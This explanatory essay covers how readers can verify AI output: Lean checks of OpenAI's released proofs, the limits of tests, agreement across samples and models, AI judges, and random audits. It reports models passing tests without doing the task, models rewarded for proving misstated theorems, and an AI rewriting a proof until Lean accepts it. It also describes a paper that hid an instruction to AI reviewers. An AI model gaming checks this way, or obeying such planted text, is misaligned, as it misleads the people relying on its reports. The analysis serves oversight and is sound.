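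On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 problems, written by an unreleased model. The company said in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that it was sharing Lean versions of many of the proofs and would add more. In notes quoted in *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), it warned that "some of the unformalized results could have issues."

The next day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (Retraction Watch, 2026) reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two depended on. OpenAI also revised 14 others, and the changes included repaired proofs and corrected statements.

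None of the three withdrawn manuscripts had Lean code, according to Xena. This is only weak evidence that Lean prevents sign errors, because all three withdrawals came from a single error, and about 55% of the manuscripts had no Lean code, so an error placed at random would more likely than not have fallen among them. A better reason to expect Lean to prevent sign errors is that its kernel rejects any step that doesn't follow from the previous ones.

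The share with Lean code depends on what is counted. Leech and colleagues reported on 10 October that 42% came with a complete Lean certificate, but that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. A month later, Xena reported that about 45% of the papers had some Lean code. For about 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code, though, the code didn't state the paper's main theorem. For example, one paper claims to prove an algebra conjecture open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is one of the paper's corollaries. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered everything, but a reader who sees "checked in Lean" beside a paper could easily assume that it does.

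Xena's author recommends four questions for any such paper:

1. Does the Lean statement match the one in the paper?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does it prove the theorem as stated?
4. Does it exploit a bug in Lean's kernel?

In mid-November, nobody had yet answered all four questions for many of OpenAI's papers, though the author had no reason to expect failures. Answering them can take a lot of computing power. When Anthropic asked the author to look at its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the code ran out of memory on the author's own computer and compiled only on a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

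In December, OpenAI posted six papers on the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which says that any smooth space with the overall shape of a four-dimensional sphere also has the same smooth structure. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) reports that Lean accepted a proof of one counterexample, which is enough to refute the conjecture. The papers also claim that there are infinitely many counterexamples, which a proof of one doesn't establish.

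Even when the theorem stated in Lean matches the one in the paper, the Lean proof may differ from the written proof. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) point out that an AI translating a written proof into Lean can change the argument until Lean accepts it. They conclude that this happened with OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, and that the Lean proof doesn't correspond to the written one. They also prove that no computer program can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical writing, though this doesn't rule out carefully checking a particular statement. If the theorem is stated correctly in Lean, readers who only need the theorem can rely on the Lean proof, but readers who want to reuse a step from the paper need to check that step separately.

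### Tests check only a sample

Most programs come with tests instead of proofs. A test runs a program on one input and compares the result with the expected one, so a set of tests checks only a sample of what the program does.

Suppose the nurse's program estimates kidney function with a standard formula, (140 − age) × weight ÷ (72 × creatinine), where creatinine is a waste product measured in the blood. The program should multiply the result by 0.85 for women and halve the dose if the adjusted result is below 30, but the model leaves out the 0.85.

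| Patient | Creatinine | Correct estimate | Program's estimate | Correct dose | Program's dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man, 40, 72 kg | 1.0 | 100 | 100 | Full | Full |
| Man, 80, 60 kg | 2.0 | 25 | 25 | Half | Half |
| Woman, 60, 72 kg | 1.0 | 68 | 80 | Full | Full |
| Woman, 75, 72 kg | 2.0 | 28 | 33 | Half | Full |

If the first three patients serve as the tests, the program passes them all. The third is a woman, but the test checks only the dose, and both estimates are well above 30. But the program would give the fourth patient twice the correct dose.

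The mistake changes the dose only for women whose uncorrected estimate is between 30 and about 35. If they make up 2% of patients, a test set of ten random patients would miss the mistake 82% of the time, and a set of a hundred would miss it 13% of the time. To be 95% confident that a program is wrong for fewer than one patient in a thousand, the nurse would need to test about 3,000 random patients without a failure. Well-chosen tests require far fewer patients, and a few women with estimates just above and below 30 would probably expose this mistake.

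Sampling works much better for the Jacobian map because its determinant is a polynomial of degree at most 18. Suppose we choose each coordinate of a test point at random from a million values. If the determinant isn't −2 everywhere, the chance that it equals −2 at that point is at most 18 in a million. Programs have no such limit, because a single line can make a program behave differently on one input than on all the others.

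A proof can cover every input, but only for the property in its statement. De Moura (2026) describes in *Lean* how an AI converted zlib, a file compression library, into Lean. The new version passed the existing tests, and the AI then proved that compressing and decompressing any data under one gibibyte returns the original. A program that returned every file unchanged would satisfy the same theorem without compressing anything. Tests remain useful for properties the theorem leaves out, such as how much smaller the files become.

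Tests can also reject correct programs. SWE-bench Verified, once a leading benchmark for coding models, ran tests on their fixes to real software problems. Epoch AI's "SWE-bench Verified" (September 2026) reports that OpenAI declared in February that the benchmark had lost its value. Models had seen some of the problems in training, so a high score might have reflected memorization, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions.

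Passing tests is also not enough to get a change accepted into a project. In 2025, METR had an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 18 tasks from open-source projects. It passed the maintainers' tests on 38% of them, but METR judged that none of its changes could be merged as they were, because of problems such as missing documentation and poor code quality. "FrontierCode 2.0" (Cognition, October 2026) presents a benchmark that grades changes on whether a maintainer would merge them. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% on it, the best result in Anthropic's November comparison. So models have improved a good deal since 2025, but maintainers' standards are still hard to meet.

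Models sometimes satisfy the tests without doing the task. In 2025, METR reported that OpenAI's o3 did this in 30% of its attempts at one set of research-engineering tasks, but in 0.7% at a larger set of software tasks. These rates are for an old model, but the large difference between them suggests that the chance a passing result is genuine depends heavily on the task and its tests.

### Training against a checker

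A checker is sound if it never accepts an output that lacks the property it checks. Lean is sound apart from any remaining bugs. A set of tests is sound for the claim that the program works on the tested inputs, but not for the claim that it works in general. Passing a sound checker remains reliable evidence of the property even when a model is trained against that checker, because no output can earn the reward without having the property. Any remaining errors are in whatever the checker doesn't cover.

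Suppose a model writes both the formal statement and its proof, and training rewards it whenever Lean accepts the proof. On easier problems, 10% of its attempts prove the intended statement and 2% prove a misstated one. On harder problems, 0.1% prove the intended statement and 2% prove a misstated one. Lean rejects all other attempts.

| | Easier problems | Harder problems | Both, in equal numbers |
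|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts accepted before training | 12% | 2.1% | 7% |
| Accepted proofs with the intended statement, before training | 83% | 5% | 72% |
| Attempts accepted after training | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |
| Accepted proofs with the intended statement, after training | 83% | 5% | 44% |

The figures assume that training strengthens both kinds of success equally, so the share of accepted proofs with the intended statement stays the same within each group. But the model used to fail on most harder problems, and now it usually produces a valid proof of the wrong statement on them. So a reader who trusts every accepted proof is right 44% of the time, down from 72%, even though Lean has made no mistakes.

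If someone else sets the statement beforehand, as with comparator, Lean rejects any proof of a different statement. Every accepted proof then proves the intended statement, and training can only increase the number of such proofs. For programs, too, training rewards only what is checked. When Wen and colleagues rewarded passing the two easiest tests, programs earned nothing extra for working on harder cases.

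In the slides *Machine-Checked Mathematics in the Age of AI*, de Moura asserts that models in training "will exploit every shortcut", so the kernel must be sound. He gives no measurements, and "every" seems too strong given METR's 0.7%. But a rare shortcut can become common if training keeps rewarding it, so a kernel that is sound only on typical proofs may not be enough.

### Machine-verified documents

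Cunningham (2025), in *LLM verification*, predicts that this kind of checking will spread from mathematics and programming to all other areas of knowledge work. A document would come with a checklist, ticked by several AI models, showing, for instance, whether its factual claims are accurate and its central idea is new. He recommends asking a model for both an answer and a way to verify it, such as a check of a tax return against each relevant tax rule or a check of a legal memo's citations.

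He distinguishes properties that are easy to verify, such as whether a sudoku solution is valid, a formal proof is sound or a program passes a given test, from those that are hard to verify, such as whether a medical paper's treatment works or a program does everything its specification requires. He expects AI verification to help most with the hard properties, and to be more useful when AI also generates the answers.

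A check that makes few mistakes on a single answer can be unreliable when a model uses it to choose among many. If a model has 300 ideas, each with a 1% chance of being right, a perfect check gives it a 95% chance of finding at least one that is right. But if the check also passes 1% of wrong ideas, it will accept about three right ideas and three wrong ones on average, so an accepted idea is only about 50% likely to be right.

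This is a problem for Cunningham's checklist, since an AI model's tick beside "factual claims are accurate" doesn't carry Lean's guarantee. The model's mistakes may also resemble the author's if both used similar models. Some authors also try to influence the checker. Retraction Watch describes a paper that hid an instruction to AI reviewers, in tiny text that matched the background, telling them to give it a good review. The publisher retracted the paper. Anyone can also print a tick on a document, so it is weak evidence unless readers can rerun the check.

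A checklist could also mislead because every tick looks the same. A tick for "logically consistent" might come from a thorough comparison of the document's claims, while one for "central idea is novel" might mean only that the idea was new to a model. Readers would need to know how often each kind of tick had been wrong in the past, as they do with stated confidence.

Ryan Briggs, whom Cunningham quotes, instead expects researchers' reputations to matter more, because there will be too much to read and people will want shortcuts. Cunningham replies that if AI could judge quality well enough, an unknown author with good work would no longer need a reputation. Elsewhere he expects reputation to matter less for internal properties, which depend on human judgment of the document itself, and more for external ones, which depend on facts in the world. On Freelancer.com, employers did give more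 weight to workers' reputations after a free tool made their letters less informative, which supports Briggs's prediction where quality is hard to observe. In mathematics, an author already needs little reputation for readers to accept that a theorem is true if it has a Lean proof and a short, clear statement.

### Claims that no program can certify

Many claims can't be settled by a proof or test at the time the reader has to decide. Suppose a model forecasts that a hospital will need 40 more beds next winter. A program can confirm that the arithmetic is right and that the model used last year's admission figures correctly, but the number of beds can't be confirmed until winter comes.

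Causal claims have a similar gap. If patients who took a drug recovered faster, a program can recompute the difference and check the statistical method. But doctors may have given the drug mainly to healthier patients, and no check of the calculation can rule that out. A randomised trial could provide good evidence but would cost much more. A formal proof could show that the drug causes recovery under certain assumptions, such as no unmeasured differences between the groups, but a person would still have to decide whether those assumptions hold.

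Judgments, such as whether a patient should accept a treatment with serious side effects, may have no reference answer to check against. The patient can ask a model to list the facts behind its advice and check those, but the facts don't determine how much a year of better health is worth to them.

A proof in Lean could establish that the nurse's dosing program applies the formula correctly to every possible age, weight and blood result. It would not show whether the formula suits a patient whose kidney function is changing from day to day, which is a medical question that a pharmacist can help answer.

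## When agreement between answers is evidence

If no proof or test can settle a question, a nurse can still ask the model again. Getting the same dosing advice in ten separate conversations is some evidence for that advice. If the model gives three conflicting versions, at least two are wrong. Agreement of this kind is a cue because the nurse has to find it by comparing answers. Other cues include agreement between different models, the probabilities a model assigns to its words, and its internal activity.

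### Sorting ten answers by meaning

Repeated sampling works because a language model usually picks each word partly at random. A setting called the temperature controls how random the choice is. At zero, a model gives nearly the same answer every time, so agreement means very little. The nurse should use the same wording each time and start a new conversation for each attempt, so that earlier answers can't influence later ones.

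The next step is to sort the answers by meaning. "Halve the dose" and "give 50% of the usual amount" belong together, though they share few words. "Halve it below 30" and "halve it below 50" differ by one digit and belong apart. Farquhar and colleagues automated this sorting in 2024 with a method called semantic entropy. A second model checks whether two answers each imply the other, and puts them in the same group if they do. *HalluScan* (2026) gives a simple version of the calculation, in which *p* is each group's share of the answers:

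H = −Σ p ln p

Suppose seven of the ten answers are to halve the dose, two are to quarter it, and one is to leave it alone. The three groups contribute 0.25, 0.32 and 0.23 to the entropy, which totals 0.80. The entropy would be 0 if all ten answers matched and 2.30 if all ten differed.

Entropy measures how much the model's answers to a question vary, so it can't show the nurse which answer to prefer. It is 0.80 for the whole set of ten, whether she is considering the lone "leave it alone" or the seven answers that say to halve the dose. An even split between two answers has a lower entropy, 0.69, even though neither has a majority. To judge one answer, the nurse would do better to use the share of the ten that agree on it. Like stated confidence, that share needs to be checked against past results, because a 70% share isn't a 70% chance of being right.

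Later versions change the grouping or the weights. *OpenHalDet* (2026) weights each answer by the probability the model gave it. *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (2026) groups answers with a multilingual tool that represents meaning as numbers. *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing* (2025) describes a method that treats similarity as a matter of degree, with no sharp groups.

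*Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) scores individual claims, which suits long answers better. It draws 25 fresh answers, checks whether each one supports the claim, contradicts it or does neither, and calculates the entropy of those three shares. A claim that all 25 contradict would score 0, the same as one that all 25 support, so a reader also needs to know whether the answers mostly support or contradict the claim.

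For short answers, the simplest method, counting shared words, may be enough. Mittal and Mittal found that it was statistically tied with semantic entropy on trivia questions. But the small models they tested answered only 5 to 12 questions correctly in each comparison, so the test could have missed a large difference.

### Word probabilities and internal activity

A model computes a probability for every possible next token, and a low probability can mark a guess. Checking them requires only one answer, so it takes much less computation than sampling ten. However, many commercial services don't provide these probabilities, and *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that users then have to estimate them by sampling repeatedly.

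Token probabilities also mix uncertainty about facts with uncertainty about wording. If a model assigns nearly all its probability to halving the dose but splits it between "halve" and "reduce by half", each phrase gets a fairly low probability. Semantic entropy avoids this by adding up the probabilities of answers that mean the same thing.

Researchers with full access to a model can also read its internal activity, for example with an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activity. MINT Research's *Alignment and Control* (2026) describes a test by Fornasiere and colleagues, who gave one model a fixation on Italian food and another a fixation on military submarines, then built an oracle from each. Each oracle detected the other model's fixation but tended to miss that of the model it was built from. Twenty models with secret words showed the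 same pattern. The result is a reason to doubt that a tool built from a model can reliably find that model's mistakes, although a fixation is different from a false belief.

### An audit of Apple's on-device model

Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026) compared repeated sampling with signs of reliability that take less computation in *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*. They audited the model of about 3 billion parameters that Apple lets outside developers build into their apps. The model runs on the user's device, usually with no larger model to fall back on.

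On 110 questions with a false premise, such as questions about things that don't exist, the model made up a confident answer 69% of the time, compared with 7–26% for three similar models. It also refused to summarise 18% of harmless texts, while the other three refused none. Its stated confidence on factual questions averaged 98.8%.

The researchers then took 3,019 short answers with a stated confidence of at least 80%, of which only 858 were right. They trained a classifier on 15 features that a user could see, including length, readability, hedging and stated confidence, to predict which answers were right. It reached an AUROC of 0.55, and a more flexible classifier reached 0.57.

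Both results are slightly better than chance, so Pandey and colleagues aren't quite right to call them statistically indistinguishable from it. The statistical test shows only that they fall below 0.60, the researchers' chosen minimum for a useful filter. Their claim that the model's errors were harder to spot than those of any similar model also conflicts with their own figure for Gemma, 0.542. Still, an AUROC of 0.55 is almost useless to someone deciding whether to believe an answer.

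They also tested individual signs on trivia questions and school maths problems, this time letting the model write freely.

| Sign | AUROC, trivia | AUROC, maths |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.529 | 0.519 |
| Hedging compared with self-checking | 0.543 | 0.590 |
| Length of the response | 0.513 | 0.680 |
| Agreement among five samples | 0.749 | 0.789 |

Length predicted errors only in maths, probably because the model wrote more when a problem was harder. The hedging measure added nothing once the researchers accounted for length. Agreement was the only sign that worked well on both kinds of question.

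Pandey and colleagues then had the system decline to answer when its five samples disagreed too much. For 103 factual questions, the published percentages imply these counts:

| | One answer | Declining on disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers given | 44 | 24 |
| Wrong answers given | 59 | 5 |
| Questions declined | 0 | 74 |

The rule removed most of the wrong answers and raised the share of given answers that were right from 43% to 83%, but it also withheld nearly half of the right ones. If the 24 right answers it gave were among the original 44, right answers were about six times as likely to pass the rule as wrong ones.

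On 76 false-premise questions, the number of confidently invented answers fell from 57 to 2. This drop is less informative than it looks, because a system that declined every question would have scored perfectly.

Repeated sampling requires computing five answers to every question, which uses battery and time, though a device can generate them in parallel. An app could also reserve repeated sampling for questions where a mistake would be serious.

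These error rates come from one small model, and the researchers didn't record which version they tested. Agreement is useful beyond that model, though. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, used agreement among five samples from GPT-5-nano to decide which test questions to send to the much stronger Claude Opus 4.8. Agreement predicted whether GPT-5-nano was correct with an AUROC of 0.90. Sending Opus the questions on which the samples disagreed was 11 percentage points more accurate than mixing the two models at random for the same cost.

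### Mistakes that repeat

Repeated sampling can't catch a mistake that the model makes every time. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) asked an 8-billion-parameter model each question ten times. For about 12% of its wrong answers, all ten outputs were identical.

Suppose 60% of right answers come out identical all ten times, compared with 12% of wrong answers. Ten matching answers then have a likelihood ratio of 5, which would raise a nurse's confidence in the answer from 50% to 83%. Asking ten more times would hardly help, because a model that has learned a false formula will usually repeat it.

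*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) separates these two kinds of error. In its experiment, 15 small models estimated quantities. When a model answered the same question repeatedly, its answers scattered around their average with almost no correlation, so averaging cancelled the scatter. But the averages were often wrong, and in the same direction across models. The errors in two models' averages had a correlation of 0.83 across questions, or about 0.65 on measures that give extreme questions less influence.

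A formula in *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) estimates roughly how much correlated errors weaken agreement as evidence. If the errors of *N* attempts have an average correlation of *ρ*, the attempts count as about N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent votes. At a correlation of 0.3, eight attempts count as about 2.6 votes, and no number of attempts counts as more than about 3.3. Chen measured a correlation of 0.80 between samples from one model and 0.42 among six different models of similar accuracy. Five samples from the one model therefore count as about 1.2 votes, and five answers from different models count as about 1.9.

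Five samples add little as votes, but their level of agreement is still a good warning. These correlations measure whether attempts are wrong on the same questions, and those attempts can still give different wrong answers. A majority vote doesn't correct such errors, but a reader who sees the disagreement can look up the dose.

### Three models that are each right 80% of the time

A nurse might ask three models whether a drug's dose needs to be halved. Each model is right 80% of the time on such questions. Because there are only two possible answers, any two models that are wrong will give the same answer.

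Suppose a nurse asks three AI models a yes-or-no question, and each model is right 80% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, all three are right 51.2% of the time (0.8³) and all three are wrong 0.8% of the time (0.2³), so a unanimous answer is right 98.5% of the time. If the models always make the same mistakes, they always agree, and the nurse learns no more than from asking one.

Real models fall in between. Suppose 10% of questions are traps that all three get wrong, and each model independently gets one in nine of the rest wrong. Each is still right 80% of the time, and the correlation between their errors is 0.44, close to what Chen measured between comparable models.

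| Mistakes | Majority is right | All three agree | Unanimous answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 90% | 52% | 98.5% |
| Half come from shared traps | 87% | 73% | 86% |
| Always the same | 80% | 100% | 80% |

When the models share traps, unanimity raises the chance of a right answer only from 80% to 86%. A two-to-one majority is slightly more reliable in this example, at 89%, because the traps fool every model and so never split the vote. Real traps wouldn't fool every model every time, so this isn't a reason to prefer a split vote. But a unanimous vote deserves much less trust than the independent case suggests.

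In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often models share wrong answers. On one set of four-option questions, covering 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, when random choice would give 33%. On another set, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same developer shared more errors. So did more accurate models, even across developers, so the three best models don't give the nurse three independent opinions.

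In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, below the best single model's 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but majority voting provided no way to identify which one.

Chen found that a majority vote could also be less accurate than the group's best model on harder general questions. Across all 455 groups of three from 15 models, the vote was on average 10 percentage points less accurate, mainly because two weaker models could outvote a strong one. When the models were about equally good, a vote among three different models beat a vote among three samples from the best one by about 2.7 points. So the nurse should ask models of similar quality and expect only a small gain.

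Estimates based on pairwise correlations can also understate how often all models fail on the same problem. Chen tested 67 models on 330 competition maths problems, and all 67 failed on 17 of them, or 5.2%. A standard statistical model fitted to the correlations predicted only about 2%. Chen also proved that pairwise correlations can't determine this rate for three or more models, because the same correlations are compatible with different rates of joint failure.

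Some of the 17 may not be real failures. An error in the answer key, or in the program that compares answers with it, would make every model look wrong. Chen had already replaced one grading program that mis-scored a model by 26 points. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) reports a multiple-choice question on which all 37 models chose the same "wrong" option, and I would check the key first there too.

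How often all the models fail together also depends on the form of the question. In Chen's tests on graduate-level science, at least one model was right on every multiple-choice question. When Chen removed the options from 79 of those questions, every model failed on 10 of them. With dozens of models and four options, at least one model will often guess right. The nurse's questions don't usually come with options, so multiple-choice results probably understate how often all the available models would be wrong.

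### A second model as judge

The nurse could also show the answer to a second model and ask whether it is right. Shared mistakes weaken this check in the same way. Suppose both models are right 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions, and the second model approves any answer that matches its own. If their mistakes are independent, it approves 80% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, a likelihood ratio of 4. With the shared traps, it approves 89% of right answers and 56% of wrong ones, and the ratio drops to 1.6.

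Kim and colleagues found this pattern when they used one model's answers to grade others. The judges overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the same developer, because they marked shared mistakes as correct. They also understated the accuracy of stronger models, because a judge that gets a question wrong will mark the right answer as wrong. A nurse who asks a weaker model to check a stronger one should therefore expect some false alarms.

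Judging is harder still when there is no agreed answer. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could tell which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers preferred. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their scores. The benchmark kept only judgments in which the researchers were strongly confident and the two proposals' scores differed by at least two points, which left 92 pairs of proposals.

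The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' preference 60% of the time, and almost all the models were within two standard deviations of guessing. Baig and colleagues estimate that another researcher would match that preference 77% of the time. Their estimate takes each proposal's score from a randomly chosen researcher in the other discussion pair, so the two scores might come from different people. On the 50 pairs of proposals where one other researcher had scored both, agreement was 83%.

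Baig and colleagues also found that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both ranked among the leading models on general tests of AI agents. With 92 pairs, a model that guessed could easily score from 40% to 60%, so small differences between models mean little. Still, more capable models haven't clearly become better judges of these proposals.

This doesn't show that models have poor research judgment in general. Fable 5 scored 69% on 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. The labels also record what researchers preferred, and nobody ran the proposed experiments to see which was more useful. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) instead scored models by their results. The models designed experiments on eight AI research problems, and another model wrote the code. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, needed less than half as much compute as the best human expert to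 reach the same score, though the margin of error is wide. It could learn from each experiment before designing the next, whereas a judge in TASTE saw only the proposals.

### What training does to agreement

Training could make agreement a weaker sign of reliability even if nobody deliberately rewards agreement. Kim and colleagues cite 2024 work by Wu and others, who found that code written by a language model varied less than the code it was trained on. The loss of variety was worse in models trained with RLHF, and changing the temperature didn't fix it. If a model's wrong answers become as uniform as its right ones, the nurse can't tell them apart by asking again.

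Training can make a model's answers agree on the right answer or a wrong one, depending on what it rewards. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question 40% of the time and the same wrong answer the other 60%. If a reward for correctness multiplies the right answer's odds by ten, its share rises to 87%, and most samples agree on it. If the grader can't check the answer and the reward multiplies the wrong answer's odds by ten instead, that answer's share rises to 94%, and most samples agree on a mistake. Token probabilities change in the same way. This may help explain a chart, reproduced by Kalai and colleagues, in which GPT-4's token probabilities match its accuracy less closely after reinforcement learning.

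A developer might also reward agreement directly, which needs no answer key. The model would answer each question many times and earn a reward whenever it gave its most common answer. Suppose that answer makes up 90% of samples when it is right and 60% when it is wrong. The table shows how often all five of five samples would give that answer as training multiplies its odds.

| Odds multiplied by | All five agree, answer right | All five agree, answer wrong | Likelihood ratio |
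|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no training) | 59% | 8% | 7.6 |
| 10 | 95% | 72% | 1.3 |
| 100 | 99% | 97% | 1.03 |

Agreement then saturates, as citations did under an equal bonus, and turns from a cue into a signal. The model's accuracy may still improve, because each answer moves closer to what a majority vote would have given. A developer who tracks only accuracy could therefore miss that agreement has become weaker evidence.

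Ordinary training doesn't seem to have gone that far. GPT-5-nano had presumably been through a lot of reinforcement learning before Chen tested it, and agreement among its answers still predicted correctness well. Agreement between models from different developers should also be harder to erode this way, since no developer controls the others' answers. But similar training data and graders could still lead the models to the same mistakes.

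Training might also strengthen the cue. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* proposes training a model on several differently worded versions of each answer, so that its responses vary more when it is uncertain. This would expose more of the mistakes that the model now repeats in all ten answers, provided that the extra variety changes the meaning of wrong answers but only the wording of right ones. If the training also made the model contradict itself on doses it had been getting right, the nurse would look those up needlessly.

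## How much to check and who should pay for errors

Once the nurse has read the answer, its stated confidence and its citations, she still has to decide whether to use the dose. Her decision depends on how likely the answer is to be right and how much harm a mistake could do.

### Combining the signals

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose 70% of a model's answers to dosing questions are right, or odds of 2.33 to 1. A confident tone has a likelihood ratio of 1.1, and a stated confidence of 95% has a ratio of 1.5. Multiplying the odds by both ratios gives odds of 3.85 to 1, or a 79% probability that the answer is right.

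The nurse then picks one citation at random and reads it. Suppose a random citation supports its claim in 90% of right answers and 15% of wrong ones, a ratio of 6. If the citation supports its claim, the odds that the answer is right rise to 23.1 to 1, a probability of 96%. If it doesn't, the probability falls to 31%. The nurse therefore learns much more from this one check than from tone and stated confidence together.

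Multiplying ratios is correct only if the signals are independent both among right answers and among wrong ones. Tone and stated confidence probably aren't, but even if tone adds no information once the nurse knows the stated confidence, the final probability is still 95%.

Dependence does more harm when it involves a strong signal. Suppose the model tends to state 95% confidence when it has found an article that agrees with it. Confident wrong answers would then have supporting citations more often than other wrong answers, say 30% of the time instead of 15%. The citation's ratio drops from 6 to 3 and the final probability falls to 92%, so the risk of a wrong dose rises from about 4% to 8%.

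More signals make the problem worse. Suppose the model found a clearly written article for 80% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones. Three signals (a confident tone, a high percentage and precise detail) each appear 90% of the time when it found such an article and 10% of the time when it didn't. Each signal alone is 1.76 times as likely to appear on a right answer as on a wrong one. Multiplying the three ratios gives 5.5, which would raise a 70% probability of being right to 93%. But all three appear together on 58% of right answers and 29% of wrong ones, so the true ratio is 2 and the probability is 82%. Adding more signals of this kind can't push the ratio above 2, because they are only evidence that the model found the article.

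*ANCHOR* (2026) gives a formula for this dependence. Among answers of one kind, right or wrong, two signals with a shared cause have a covariance of

β(1 − β)(2θ₁ − 1)(2θ₂ − 1)

where β is the share of answers with the cause, and θ₁ and θ₂ are the chances that each signal appears when the cause is present. (The formula assumes that each signal appears with probability 1 − θ when the cause is absent.) In the example, the covariance is 0.10 among right answers and 0.15 among wrong ones. It would be zero if the signals were independent.

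Repeated medical tests have the same problem. *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* explains that when two tests are dependent, the second test's accuracy differs between people who tested positive on the first and people who tested negative. The nurse can allow for this with a record of past answers. Among answers marked 95%, she would count how often a randomly chosen citation held up for right answers and for wrong ones, and use the ratio of those two rates instead of the ratio for all answers.

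People often don't make this correction. *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* (Enke and Zimmermann, 2019) found in experiments that many people count correlated signals twice, and that complexity was an important reason.

Adding more AI checkers has a similar limit. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) shows that the errors that survive early checks are those most likely to fool that kind of checker, so later checks add progressively less. If one wrong answer in ten fools every checker of a given kind, no number of those checkers can provide a likelihood ratio above 10. The paper also cites Kohli's finding that nine leading models from seven families, acting as judges, provided only about as much information as two independent votes.

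### How many citations to check

Suppose an answer has 20 citations, two of them bad. If the nurse checks five at random, the chance that she misses both is (15 × 14)/(20 × 19), or 55%, so she finds at least one 45% of the time. Checking ten raises this to 76%. To reach 95%, she would have to check 16 of the 20.

Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *More Claims, Less Evidence*, ask what the nurse learns when every checked claim holds. If *f* of *n* claims are bad and the nurse checks *b* of them, the chance of missing every bad one is

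q = C(n − f, b) / C(n, b)

where C(*n*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *n*. A fully sound answer always passes, so a pass has a likelihood ratio of 1/q. Suppose half of all answers are sound and the rest have two bad citations among 20. After five clean checks, the chance that the answer is sound rises from 50% to only 64%, and after ten it rises to 81%.

An author can weaken the check by adding true claims. Bańka and Chudziak found that when a text had two bad claims and a reader checked five claims, it passed 22% of the time if it had 10 claims and 88% of the time if it had 80. A pass meant an 82% chance that the shorter text was sound, compared with 53% for the longer one. To be at least 80% sure that a passing text was sound, a reader would need to check 5 of 10 claims or 40 of 80. The effect was much smaller when the number of bad claims grew in proportion to the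 text.

They assembled the test texts from claims already labelled as supported or unsupported, and assumed that checks never fail. The test therefore confirms the arithmetic but doesn't show how often real AI answers have this pattern. The nurse still has a reason to ask for a short answer, since a long one with the same number of mistakes takes more work to check.

### Why some checks should be random

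If the nurse always opens the first five citations, she will miss two bad ones further down. If she picks five at random, she has a 45% chance of finding at least one of them, wherever they are. This matters most when a grader checks answers during training, because a grader who opens only the first five citations rewards answers that have good ones at the top.

Some claims are too important to leave to chance. The nurse should always check the dose, and sample at random from the rest.

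*Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2026) combines the two approaches for a long series of answers. An expert reviews every answer whose confidence is below a threshold, plus a random share of the others, say 5%. An error found in a random check raises the threshold sharply, because it represents about 20 errors among the high-confidence answers. An error found in an answer below the threshold lowers the threshold slightly.

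With this method, the share of errors that escape review provably approaches a chosen target, such as 10%, even if the confidence scores are useless and the AI system adapts to every past audit, as long as the system can't predict which answers the random checks will pick. But with useless scores, the method would have to send about 90% of answers to the expert to meet a 10% target.

The guarantee also takes a long time to become useful. The gap between the actual share and the target is at most (1/η + 1/γ)/N, where γ is the random-check rate, η controls how fast the threshold moves, and N is the expected number of errors so far. If γ is 0.05 and η is 0.01, the gap could still be 10 percentage points after 1,200 expected errors and 1 point after 12,000. A large hospital system might see that many errors, but one nurse wouldn't. The proof also assumes the expert never makes a mistake.

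A few random audits can reveal a common problem but are likely to miss a rare one. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) proposes testing whether staff at AI companies understand the research that AI does for them. It calculates that if a quarter of the work would fail, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If only 1% would fail, the chance drops to 16%, and reaching 99% would take 459 audits.

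### When another check is worth the time

Bańka and Chudziak also give a rule for when to accept an answer. If a right answer gains V and a wrong one loses L, an answer is worth accepting when its probability of being right is at least L/(V + L). If a right answer saves an hour and a wrong one loses ten, the threshold is 91%. A nurse who multiplied the three related signals and got 93% would accept the answer, although the true probability, 82%, is below the threshold.

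The same comparison determines how long to keep checking. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) supposes that an error takes 5 minutes to find on average and 10 to repair, but wastes 600 if missed. Finding an error therefore saves 590 minutes. If a share *q* of drafts contain an error, the first minute of checking finds one with a probability of about *q*/5. That minute is worthwhile if it saves more than one minute on average, so *q* × 590/5 must be more than 1, which requires *q* to be above about 0.85%.

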